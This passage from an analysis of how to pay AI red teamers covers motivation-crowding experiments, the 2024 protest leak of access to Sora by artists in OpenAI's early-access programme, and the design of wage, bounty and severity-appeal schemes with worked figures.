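Early access also filters testers, because a company mostly invites people it has heard of. This is unfair and can affect the findings. People with no time to volunteer may know about failures that the usual testers never encounter, such as bad advice about welfare benefits or poor answers in a language few researchers speak. Kim and colleagues could draw on the experience of graduates from regional universities in South Korea because they sought them out and paid them.

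### Can a small payment be worse than none?

Paying volunteers would let more people take part, but it might also change why they test. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that rewards can weaken a person's own interest in a task, an effect called motivation crowding. In an experiment that Edward Deci published in 1971, students played with a puzzle in three sessions. One group earned money for solving it, but only in the second session. In the third session, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students who were never paid.

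*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) reviews the experiments that followed. Rewards significantly reduced people's interest only when the rewards depended on results. Fixed payments and rewards that people heard about only afterwards had no such effect, and praise increased their interest.

Those experiments mostly measured what people did once the rewards had stopped. Gneezy and Rustichini tested how people perform while the reward is still on offer. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions that depended more on effort than on knowledge. Everyone received 60 Israeli shekels (NIS), or about $17, for turning up. One group of 40 earned nothing more, while the other three groups also earned money for each correct answer. The lowest rate was NIS 0.10, or about three US cents.

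In a second experiment, 90 pairs of high-school pupils went door to door collecting for charity. All heard a talk about why the cause mattered and knew the organisers would publish how much each pair collected. Some pairs were also promised a share of what they raised.

| Experiment | Payment for results | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Test | None | 28.4 correct answers |
| Test | NIS 0.10 per correct answer | 23.1 correct answers |
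| Test | NIS 1 per correct answer | 34.7 correct answers |
| Test | NIS 3 per correct answer | 34.1 correct answers |
| Charity collection | None | NIS 239 per pair |
| Charity collection | 1% of the donations | NIS 154 per pair |
| Charity collection | 10% of the donations | NIS 219 per pair |

Groups offered the smallest payment gave 19% fewer correct answers and collected 36% less money for charity than unpaid groups. Even the pairs offered 10% collected slightly less than the unpaid pairs, though chance could explain that difference. If the 10% had come out of the donations, the charity would have kept about NIS 197 from each pair, compared with NIS 239 from each unpaid pair of pupils.

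Managers may not expect this. The researchers asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn NIS 1 for each question a test-taker got right. They could give the test-taker a tenth of that or keep it all, and 46 chose to give the tenth.

The journal version, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), became a standard reference on the subject. But the evidence that a small payment does harm is weaker than it looks from the averages. If payment made no difference, a gap as large as the one between no payment and the lowest rate would still appear by chance about 9% of the time in the test and 10% in the collection. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. There is much stronger evidence that NIS 1 per answer produces better results than NIS 0.10.

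Many of the poor results came from people who seem to have given up. Eight students on the lowest rate got nothing right, compared with four who had no rate. Nine pairs on 1% collected nothing, compared with three unpaid pairs. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers, the averages for the lowest rate and no rate were 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving up is one way to respond to an insulting offer, so this doesn't refute the idea. But the results suggest that a developer who offers a token payment might lose a few testers altogether while barely affecting the rest.

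Decision Science News' *IQ or Financial Incentives?* describes how Ondrej Rydval and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed the test scores to compare the effects of money and ability. The middle-ranking students in any two pay groups differed by at most 13 correct answers. Within each of the two best-paid groups, the top and bottom students differed by more than 30. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing testers well than by adjusting their pay.

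One of the original researchers later failed to reproduce the result. In *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, Dessí and Rustichini (2011) gave 278 people at the University of Toulouse a 27-question intelligence test. People paid a flat €15 scored 18.0 on average, those paid €15 plus one cent per correct answer scored 18.2, and those paid only €1 per correct answer scored 19.4. None of the differences was statistically significant. The people paid €1 per correct answer spent longer on the questions, but the extra time did little to raise their scores.

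Dessí and Rustichini suspect that the Toulouse students were already trying hard because the test was new to them and let them compare themselves with their peers. The Haifa students were answering familiar questions of the kind used to select university applicants. Some AI testers resemble the Toulouse group because they treat a well-defended model as a test of their own skill. A small bounty might neither discourage them nor make them try harder.

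There are two possible explanations for the original result. People may take a small payment as a sign that the task is dull or difficult. Or they may infer from the pay what the arrangement is for. A student who has received a fee and hears nothing more about money may feel obliged to do their best, while one who is offered three cents an answer may decide that the work is worth only that much. To distinguish between the explanations, the Toulouse researchers let 50 people choose whether to take the extra cent. They concluded that the second explanation fits better overall, but only seven people turned the money down, so this part of the evidence is weak.

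None of these people were testing AI models, but the experiments give developers who want to pay volunteers without spoiling their interest some reason to offer a fixed fee rather than a token reward for each finding. They also suggest that testers may judge a programme by what it rewards, which helps make sense of the protest over Sora.

### The artists' programme

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. It didn't release the model, but it let red teamers look for dangers and asked artists, designers and filmmakers for feedback. The artists' work served as promotion for Sora from the programme's first weeks. In March, OpenAI published some of their videos, including a short film by the Toronto company Shy Kids, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024).

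By November about 300 artists had access. OpenAI said the artists had no obligation to use Sora or give feedback, and only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves (The Decoder, *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*, 2024). Data Phoenix noted that OpenAI didn't specify what counted as responsible use or as confidential details.

The main reward for Sora's testers was free use of the tool. OpenAI also held a contest for films made with Sora. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), one of the artists in the programme put the prizes at around $1,500 and considered them low. But the artist had also exhibited alongside talented colleagues, travelled at OpenAI's expense and gained an advantage over other professionals. The artist thought that for someone who wasn't famous, the exposure was worth having and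 the terms were "more than fair".

The value of early access is hard to estimate. When OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, full use came with a $200 monthly subscription. At that price, nine months of access would have cost $1,800, or 20 hours' pay at today's median rate for red teaming. An artist who won clients because of the head start might have gained far more than that, while others might have gained nothing from it.

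None of these rewards depended on finding a failure. A film had to look good to win the contest, so artists had good reason to discard clips in which Sora went wrong. OpenAI said the artists helped it prioritise new features and safeguards, so some of their feedback was evidently useful. But the artist in Domus would have turned down the invitation if it had required reporting bugs. A developer that relied on this programme to find faults would have depended on the artists' goodwill.

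### Three hours on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2024, a group calling itself PR Puppets put up a page on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Visitors could type a description and get back a Sora video of up to ten seconds. The page also carried an open letter to OpenAI. After about three hours, OpenAI suspended access to Sora for every artist in the programme, which also disabled the page. By then visitors had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) by Jake Elwes, an artist who helped organise the protest.

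The artists leaked only access to Sora, although many headlines said they had leaked Sora itself. Their page passed each request to OpenAI's servers, where Sora kept running. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, explained that this was much less damaging than a leak of the model's code and weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with those could have run Sora on their own computers for as long as they liked. The code the artists published only connected their page to OpenAI's service, although Artnet reported that they had leaked Sora's code.

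The artist Constant Dullaart, who supported the organisers, acknowledged in *Refusing to build another highstreet* that the group had not released the model. He saw the value of the action as symbolic.

### What the artists wanted

The open letter *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, complained that hundreds of artists were testing Sora and giving feedback for free for a company worth $150 billion. A few would have their films screened through the contest, for "minimal compensation". OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The artists had joined as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but felt that OpenAI was using them to tell the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists, which they called "art washing". They said they didn't object to making art with AI.

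OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that it had been glad to offer free access. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of exploiting people's labour, since nobody had to make a video or report a bug, but it doesn't address the complaint about publicity. Someone can freely agree to test a product and still object on learning that the company mostly wants advertising.

The accounts also conflict over whether artists could publish their videos without OpenAI's approval. The artist in Domus recalled being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property rights, while the letter described a rule that OpenAI had to approve everything before it was shared. Both could be true if OpenAI approved nearly all the videos it saw, or if artists joined on different terms. Either of the two conditions that OpenAI left undefined could also have included an approval rule. If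 the letter is right, the rule also matters for red teaming, because a tester who needs permission to share a video can't easily show the public a failure.

### How many artists protested?

News reports gave numbers from about 20 to more than 600, because they were counting different groups.

| Number | Who it counts |
|---|---|
| About 300 | Artists with access to Sora |
| 17, plus others who stayed anonymous | Artists and collectives named under the letter |
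| More than 600 | People who later added their signatures in support |

Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* put the group behind the statement at around 20, which fits the number of names. Quartz counted more than 630 signatures by the next morning. The page invited anyone who agreed with the letter to sign it, though Silicon Republic described the signatories as artists. The programme had only about 300 artists, so more than half of the signatories can't have been in it.

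If the group did have 20 members, it made up about 7% of the artists with access. C21Media reported that nobody knew how many testers supported the leak. Some of the others may have stayed silent because they were happy with the programme, and others because they were afraid of losing their place in it. The artist in Domus agreed with many of the letter's points but refused to endorse its call to use open-source tools. Those tools require expensive hardware and technical skill, and the artist couldn't afford to give up Sora for them.

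### Pay, control or publicity?

Press outlets emphasized different complaints. The Decoder's headline was about unpaid work, while TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* (2024) attributed the protest to both the lack of pay and pressure to say only positive things about Sora.

Judging by the letter, the testers' main grievance seems to have been publicity. The letter opens with art washing, and the group ends its case against OpenAI by asking the company to be more open, to be friendlier to artists and to support the arts "beyond PR stunts". The group asks for fair compensation only at the end, when it addresses toolmakers in general. Explaining the protest two weeks later, Elwes emphasized legal and creative restrictions, OpenAI's use of artists' data to improve the model, and artworks that served as advertisements. Elwes also asked why OpenAI's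 copyright should be off limits if artists' work wasn't. Dullaart took the protest to be about who controls the technology.

The lack of pay still mattered, because it made the publicity harder to accept. Companies normally pay for advertising, and being asked to supply it for free is more insulting than being asked to try a new tool. The contest may have made this worse. Gneezy and Rustichini proposed that people judge an arrangement by what it rewards. If so, the artists would have concluded that OpenAI wanted films, because it offered a prize for the best film and none for the best bug report.

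This reading relies heavily on Elwes, who was only one member of the group. The collective decided not to answer Artnet's questions, and the anonymous members may have cared more about money.

### Would payment have prevented the leak?

OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay the artists. Giving 300 of them $2,000 each would have cost $600,000. Payment might have satisfied some of the protesters, but OpenAI would still have controlled what the artists shared. It might even have strengthened the charge of art washing, since critics could have said OpenAI was buying artists' approval.

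The size of the programme also made a leak likely, because one unhappy member was enough. If each of 300 artists had an independent 1% chance of sharing access with the public, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. If a fee halved each artist's chance of leaking, the overall chance would still be about 78%. This calculation is rough because real protesters influence one another, but it shows why a developer can't expect paying testers to keep everyone in a large group loyal.

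Early access also gives testers little reason to stay in a programme just before a release. The artist in Domus complained that the protesters had enjoyed the programme's benefits for months and pulled out only a few weeks before Sora became public. By then they had little exclusive use left to lose. At $200 a month, two more weeks of access were worth about $100. They would have had more to lose if OpenAI had planned to pay them a fee at the end of the programme.

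However, the organisers seem to have accepted a larger loss than that. Elwes wrote that they were also giving up any future OpenAI programmes, which could have meant more travel, exhibitions and early access. People willing to give those up for a principle might have given up a fee too.

Changing the terms would probably have helped more than money alone. OpenAI could have invited some artists to test Sora and hired others to promote it, so that everyone knew which job they were taking. It could also have let testers publish criticisms and the failures they found without approval, as long as they kept dangerous material private. That would have removed much of the reason to call the programme a publicity exercise, and it might have produced more reports of faults.

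### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had appointed a resident artist, Alexander Reben, before the leak, according to Artnet. After the leak, it promised to keep supporting artists through "grants, events, and other programs", but didn't offer to pay them for testing or to relax its approval requirement for videos. It also continued to offer early access without mentioning a fee, as in its call to safety researchers that closed in January 2025.

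The artists soon lost their exclusive access anyway, since Sora was on sale to the public by 12 December 2024. A Sora app for making and sharing short videos went viral in autumn 2025 and alarmed Hollywood, but on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting the app down (AP (2026)). The company wanted to narrow its focus and free up computing power (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). A spokesperson said the research team would continue working on simulations of the physical world to help develop robots (Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026)).

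OpenAI set 26 April as the last day for Sora's website and app, and 24 September for the service that lets other companies' software use Sora, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Individual users were due to lose access less than a year and a half after Sora's public release. The artists may still benefit from what they learned about AI video in general, but their head start with Sora itself helped them only while OpenAI kept it running.

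## Can combined forms of pay correct each other's faults?

An hourly wage pays testers even when they find nothing, but it gives them no reason to choose difficult searches. Bounties give them that reason, but testers earn nothing when a search fails. A developer can combine a lower wage with smaller bounties, so that testers can afford to look for rare failures and earn more if they find one.

### Half the wage and half the bounty

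If the invented tester with 40 hours to spend receives half the $80 hourly wage and half of each tiered bounty, the tester earns $40 an hour, plus $5 for each easy finding, $750 for each novel one and $12,500 for each severe one.

| If all 40 hours go into one kind of finding | Easy | Novel | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Expected bounties | $400 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
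| Expected pay | $2,000 | $3,100 | $4,100 |
| Developer's expected gain with the mix | −$400 | $900 | $5,900 |
| Developer's expected gain with hourly pay alone | −$1,600 | $800 | $6,800 |
| Developer's expected gain with bounties alone | $800 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The mix is never the developer's best contract for any one kind of finding, because its cost is always halfway between the other two. But it can improve the tester's choice of what to look for. On hourly pay, the tester earns $3,200 whatever they look for. With the mix, severe findings pay $2,100 more than easy ones on average, and the 82% of testers who find nothing severe still earn $1,600.

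If combined pay leads every tester to look for severe failures, the developer gains $900 more per tester than with bounties alone. Hourly pay alone would gain it even more, but only if testers spent at least 89% of their time on severe failures without a bounty, assuming they spent the rest on easy ones.

The mix also halves the standard deviation of pay for someone hunting severe failures, from about $11,200 to $5,600. One measure of how much testers dislike risk is the least cash they would accept instead of a coin toss for $25,000 or nothing. With bounties alone, testers who would accept less than about $8,900 should prefer hunting novel failures to severe ones. With the mix, that threshold drops to about $6,300. A tester who values the toss at $7,500 would therefore hunt novel failures for the full bounties but severe ones for half the bounty plus a wage.

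### Faults that survive the mix

Halving every bounty leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so it doesn't correct badly chosen prices. A tester with software that produced 20 easy findings an hour would still have an incentive to pursue those instead of severe findings.

Combined pay also still discourages work that earns no bounty. Suppose the developer wants ten hours of testing in a language few testers speak, and pays nothing extra for what the testers find. A tester who does this work gives up $625 in expected bounties for severe findings, compared with $1,250 if bounties were full-size. A tester who cares only about money will skip the work in both cases. The smaller loss matters only to testers who also care about following instructions or doing the job well. The Chinese factory experiment illustrates this risk, because it added a bonus to an hourly wage and those workers' defect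 rate nearly doubled.

Testers can also still gain from disputing severity. Under the mix, moving a finding from novel to severe is worth $11,750. If an appeal takes five hours that the tester values at $80 each, it is worth making when the chance of winning is above 3.4%. With full-size bounties the threshold is 1.7%, so the mix only slightly discourages appeals that are unlikely to succeed.

The guaranteed wage makes it harder to choose whom to hire. A tester skilled enough to find a severe failure every 50 hours would expect $20,000 a week from the full bounties but only $11,600 from the mix. Someone who never finds anything would earn nothing from the bounties and $1,600 from the mix. The mix therefore appeals most to cautious and less able testers, so the developer has to screen applicants more carefully than it would with a pure bounty. The developer could also offer both contracts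 and let testers choose, since the most confident would tend to pick the bounty.

### OpenAI's layered bounty

In November 2026 OpenAI redesigned its bounty for security flaws to combine several kinds of reward. Pogorelec reports that, taking the middle of each range, rewards for findings of medium severity or above rose on average to more than four times their earlier level. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base award of up to $30,000, which multipliers then raise, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000.

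Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives an example of the largest payout. An exceptional flaw earns $100,000. OpenAI multiplies that by 1.30 because the flaw is in a recent feature, by 1.15 because the report is of high quality, and by a further bonus because the researcher is in the top loyalty tier. The total is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

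$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The bonus for a recent feature adds the most. The same report on an older feature would earn $132,250, which is $39,675 less. Losing either of the other bonuses would reduce the payment by $22,425.

| Part of the scheme | Effort it encourages | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base award set by severity | Looking for serious flaws | Researchers exaggerate severity |
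| Report-quality multiplier | Proving a flaw reliably so that engineers can fix it | Researchers polish weak findings |
| Five loyalty tiers | Returning to the programme and learning its products | Established researchers submit newcomers' findings |
| Short campaigns with their own bonus pools | Testing newly launched features | Older features get less attention |
| Back payment | Reporting now instead of waiting for a raise | Researchers don't trust OpenAI to do it again |

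Because the bonuses are percentages, they are worth much more for severe flaws. A 15% quality bonus on a $30,000 award is $4,500, or 50 hours' pay at the median hourly rate of $90 for red teaming. On a $1,000 award it is $150, or less than two hours' pay. That suits OpenAI, since engineers most need a reliable demonstration when the flaw is dangerous.

Google has used a stronger version. Its rules in early 2025 halved the reward for a poor report and added 50% for an exceptional one, so an exceptional report earned three times as much as a poor one. To qualify as exceptional, a report had to propose a fix and explain the root cause, which helps engineers find related flaws. The bonus pays researchers to study one flaw in depth instead of moving on to the next. Someone who can only send prompts to a model would struggle to meet that standard, because the cause usually lies in the model's training.

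The loyalty tiers give researchers a reason to stay and build up knowledge, which a one-off prize doesn't. But they also pay some researchers more than others for the same flaw. If a newcomer finds a $30,000 flaw, a friend in the top tier could report it for up to $4,500 more, and the two could share the extra money.

Researchers who expect higher rewards next month have a reason to delay reporting a finding, and back payment reduces that incentive. When OpenAI raised its rewards, it applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet rewarded. It also promised to pay the difference on awards made in the previous 30 days, but not on older ones. Researchers who believe it would do the same next time lose little by reporting at once.

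How much a researcher earns still depends mainly on the severity label. According to Punto Informatico, researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let outsiders read private chats. The article also lists reading users' messages as an example of the exceptional flaws that could earn $100,000. The two flaws may have differed in how many people they exposed or how easy they were to exploit, but a twentyfold difference in pay gives researchers reason to dispute the label.

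OpenAI's scheme combines several bounties but includes no wage. Every reward requires a valid finding, so a researcher who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing, whatever the multipliers. The scheme also covers security flaws but not jailbreaks. It is a useful model of how to direct effort with bonuses, but it leaves testers with the risk of working unpaid.

A company can also pay different people in different ways. On the day it announced the new rewards, OpenAI said that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in using its models to test its defences. If OpenAI pays Cathedral for its time, it can ask the firm to search places that independent researchers would avoid. OpenAI's engineers are also using its models to find flaws, and outsiders will earn nothing for any flaw the engineers find first.

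The new scheme was a month old in early December 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from it. Useful evidence would include the number of valid findings at each severity, the share of those findings in new features, and the hours researchers spent. A higher total payout alone would show very little, because OpenAI now pays more for the same findings.

### Bonuses for novelty and for chosen targets

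Each term added to a contract can be badly designed. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, recommended that AI developers try out bounties for bias and safety problems, because outsiders had too little incentive to look for them. They also warned against creating perverse incentives, since a poorly specified bounty, for example, could draw people into the wrong work and harm the supply of talent. They listed setting pay rates for different severities as a problem to solve, and cautioned that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance about a system.

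A bonus for novelty, though sensible in itself, can draw testers away from severe failures. TechRadar reports that Google's AI bounty offers bonuses for novelty as well as for report quality. In the mixed contract above, an hour of searching earns $37.50 in expected bounties for novel findings and $62.50 for severe ones. A 50% bonus for novelty alone would raise the first figure to $56.25. Testers who dislike risk probably wouldn't look for severe failures for an expected extra $6.25 an hour. If the novelty bonus exceeded 67%, even testers who don't mind risk would switch to looking for novel findings.

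Testers can also game a novelty bonus by disguising a familiar attack, as the automated tools in *PIPETTE* did when they passed checks on wording. Honest testers can't see the developer's list of known failures, so they don't know which of their ideas will earn the bonus. If they expect only one in four of their new ideas to be new to the developer, a $1,000 bonus is worth an average of $250 per idea to them. A developer could make the bonus more effective by publishing a summary of known weaknesses, where it can do so safely.

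A developer can direct testers to a neglected area by temporarily raising the reward there. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* describe a scheme, begun in June 2023, that increases rewards for reports about chosen products by a percentage during a set period. Google's main rules later listed a temporary bonus of 75%.

Google announces the targets and dates in advance, which gives researchers time to prepare but also a reason to delay reporting flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw worth $10,000 just before a 50% bonus begins. Waiting would raise the reward to $15,000, but the researcher would get nothing if someone else reported the flaw first. Waiting pays more on average if the chance of that is below one in three, or below 43% with a 75% bonus. During the delay, attackers can still exploit the flaw. Google could remove the incentive by also paying the bonus on reports sent during the month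 before the announcement.

A developer that pays wages can assign areas instead, as the social media company in *Organization Matters* did with its keyword lists. But a tester can rush through an assigned area and call it covered, and the developer can't assign an area it hasn't thought of. Brundage and colleagues wanted red teaming to help with these "unknown unknowns", and argued that bounty programmes need a way to report problems that existing measures don't capture. A developer could set aside money for valuable findings that fit no category, but testers would have to trust its judgement, as they do with OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial jailbreaks.

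### Paying for duplicates and for empty searches

Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, a rule it sums up as "First in, best dressed". A second report can still be useful, because when two testers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much they have missed.

Suppose one tester finds 12 failures and another finds 10, with six in common. The second tester found half of the failures the first one found, which suggests that the second finds about half of all failures. The total would then be about 20. The pair have found 16, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. But both testers will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher.

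Sharing the reward would keep the second tester interested. Gray Swan's main 2025 contest did something similar by splitting some of its prize money equally among successful attacks. Testers could cheat by recruiting a friend. If two strangers report the same failure and split $9,000, each gets $4,500. If one of them passes the finding to a friend who also reports it, the two friends collect $6,000 and the stranger gets $3,000. The false duplicate would also distort the estimate, because it inflates the overlap between testers' findings and makes the system look better explored than it is.

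Companies that pay by the hour, such as Claru, already pay for searches that find nothing. Research grants also fund work before anyone knows what it will find. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company's cybersecurity grant programme had funded 28 projects in two years from over a thousand applications. Because fewer than 3% of applications were funded, researchers compete at writing proposals rather than finding flaws, and one with a confident plan may beat a better researcher who admits to being unsure.

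A bounty programme could also pay independent testers for documented searches. But if the developer pays $400 for a ten-hour search only if it finds nothing, a tester who comes across an easy failure with a $5 bounty in the ninth hour would lose $395 by reporting it. The developer should therefore pay the $400 whether or not the search finds a failure, and add any bounty on top.

Testers could still fake a search. If software can produce a convincing ten-hour log in one hour, a tester who fakes the log earns $400 an hour instead of $40. Server logs and planted faults would catch some of this cheating, but both checks cost money, so paying for searches that find nothing makes most sense in areas where a missed failure would be serious.

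Developers can also pay for better information about a model's limits, even when nobody knows how to remove them. Brundage and colleagues suggested that some bounties should reward such findings, since accurate documentation helps the people who rely on a system. Google does this on a small scale for ordinary software. Its early-2025 rules offered $100 to $500 for reports of incorrect documentation likely to lead users into an insecure setup, while other documentation gaps earned only public credit. An AI developer with a similar program could reward findings like the imaginary Nevada law, which most bounties exclude. It would also need to limit rewards for repeats, because a tester could produce hundreds of invented laws from the same weakness.

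### Who should judge severity?

In most bounty programmes, the company that pays for a finding also decides how serious it is. At Google, a reward panel chooses the final amount at its discretion. The rules limit that discretion with fixed reductions and worked examples. One reduction applies when an attacker would already need access to the victim's account. In one example, a flaw that takes a million requests to exploit earns only $300 despite an exceptional report. Researchers can use such examples to predict the panel's decisions.

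Google also asks people to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and says the panel will consider the greatest harm the flaw could do. This gives researchers less reason to delay a report while they build a more alarming demonstration. But the same rules base rewards on the impact a researcher has shown, so a cautious researcher may still delay.

Using outside judges would take the rating of findings away from the company, which has a direct interest in a low rating. Gray Swan's main 2025 contest let testers appeal to government experts, though the appeals concerned whether an attack had succeeded more than how much harm it could do. Brundage and colleagues proposed outside audits of AI developers and suggested that auditors could also assess the quality of red teaming. That role could naturally extend to ruling on disputed findings, but judges' incentives matter as much as testers'.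 A judge who depends on one developer for work has a reason to rate findings low. If testers chose the judge, the most generous judges would get the most cases. Drawing judges at random from a pool and paying them a fixed fee per case would weaken the motives to rate findings too low or too high.

Free appeals would also attract hopeless cases. If testers under the mixed contract had to leave a $1,000 deposit, refundable only if the judge raised the rating to severe, the chance of winning needed to make an appeal worthwhile would rise from 3.4% to about 11%. But a deposit deters people who are short of money as well as people with weak cases, and a tester who has spent weeks on an unpaid search may not have $1,000 to spare.
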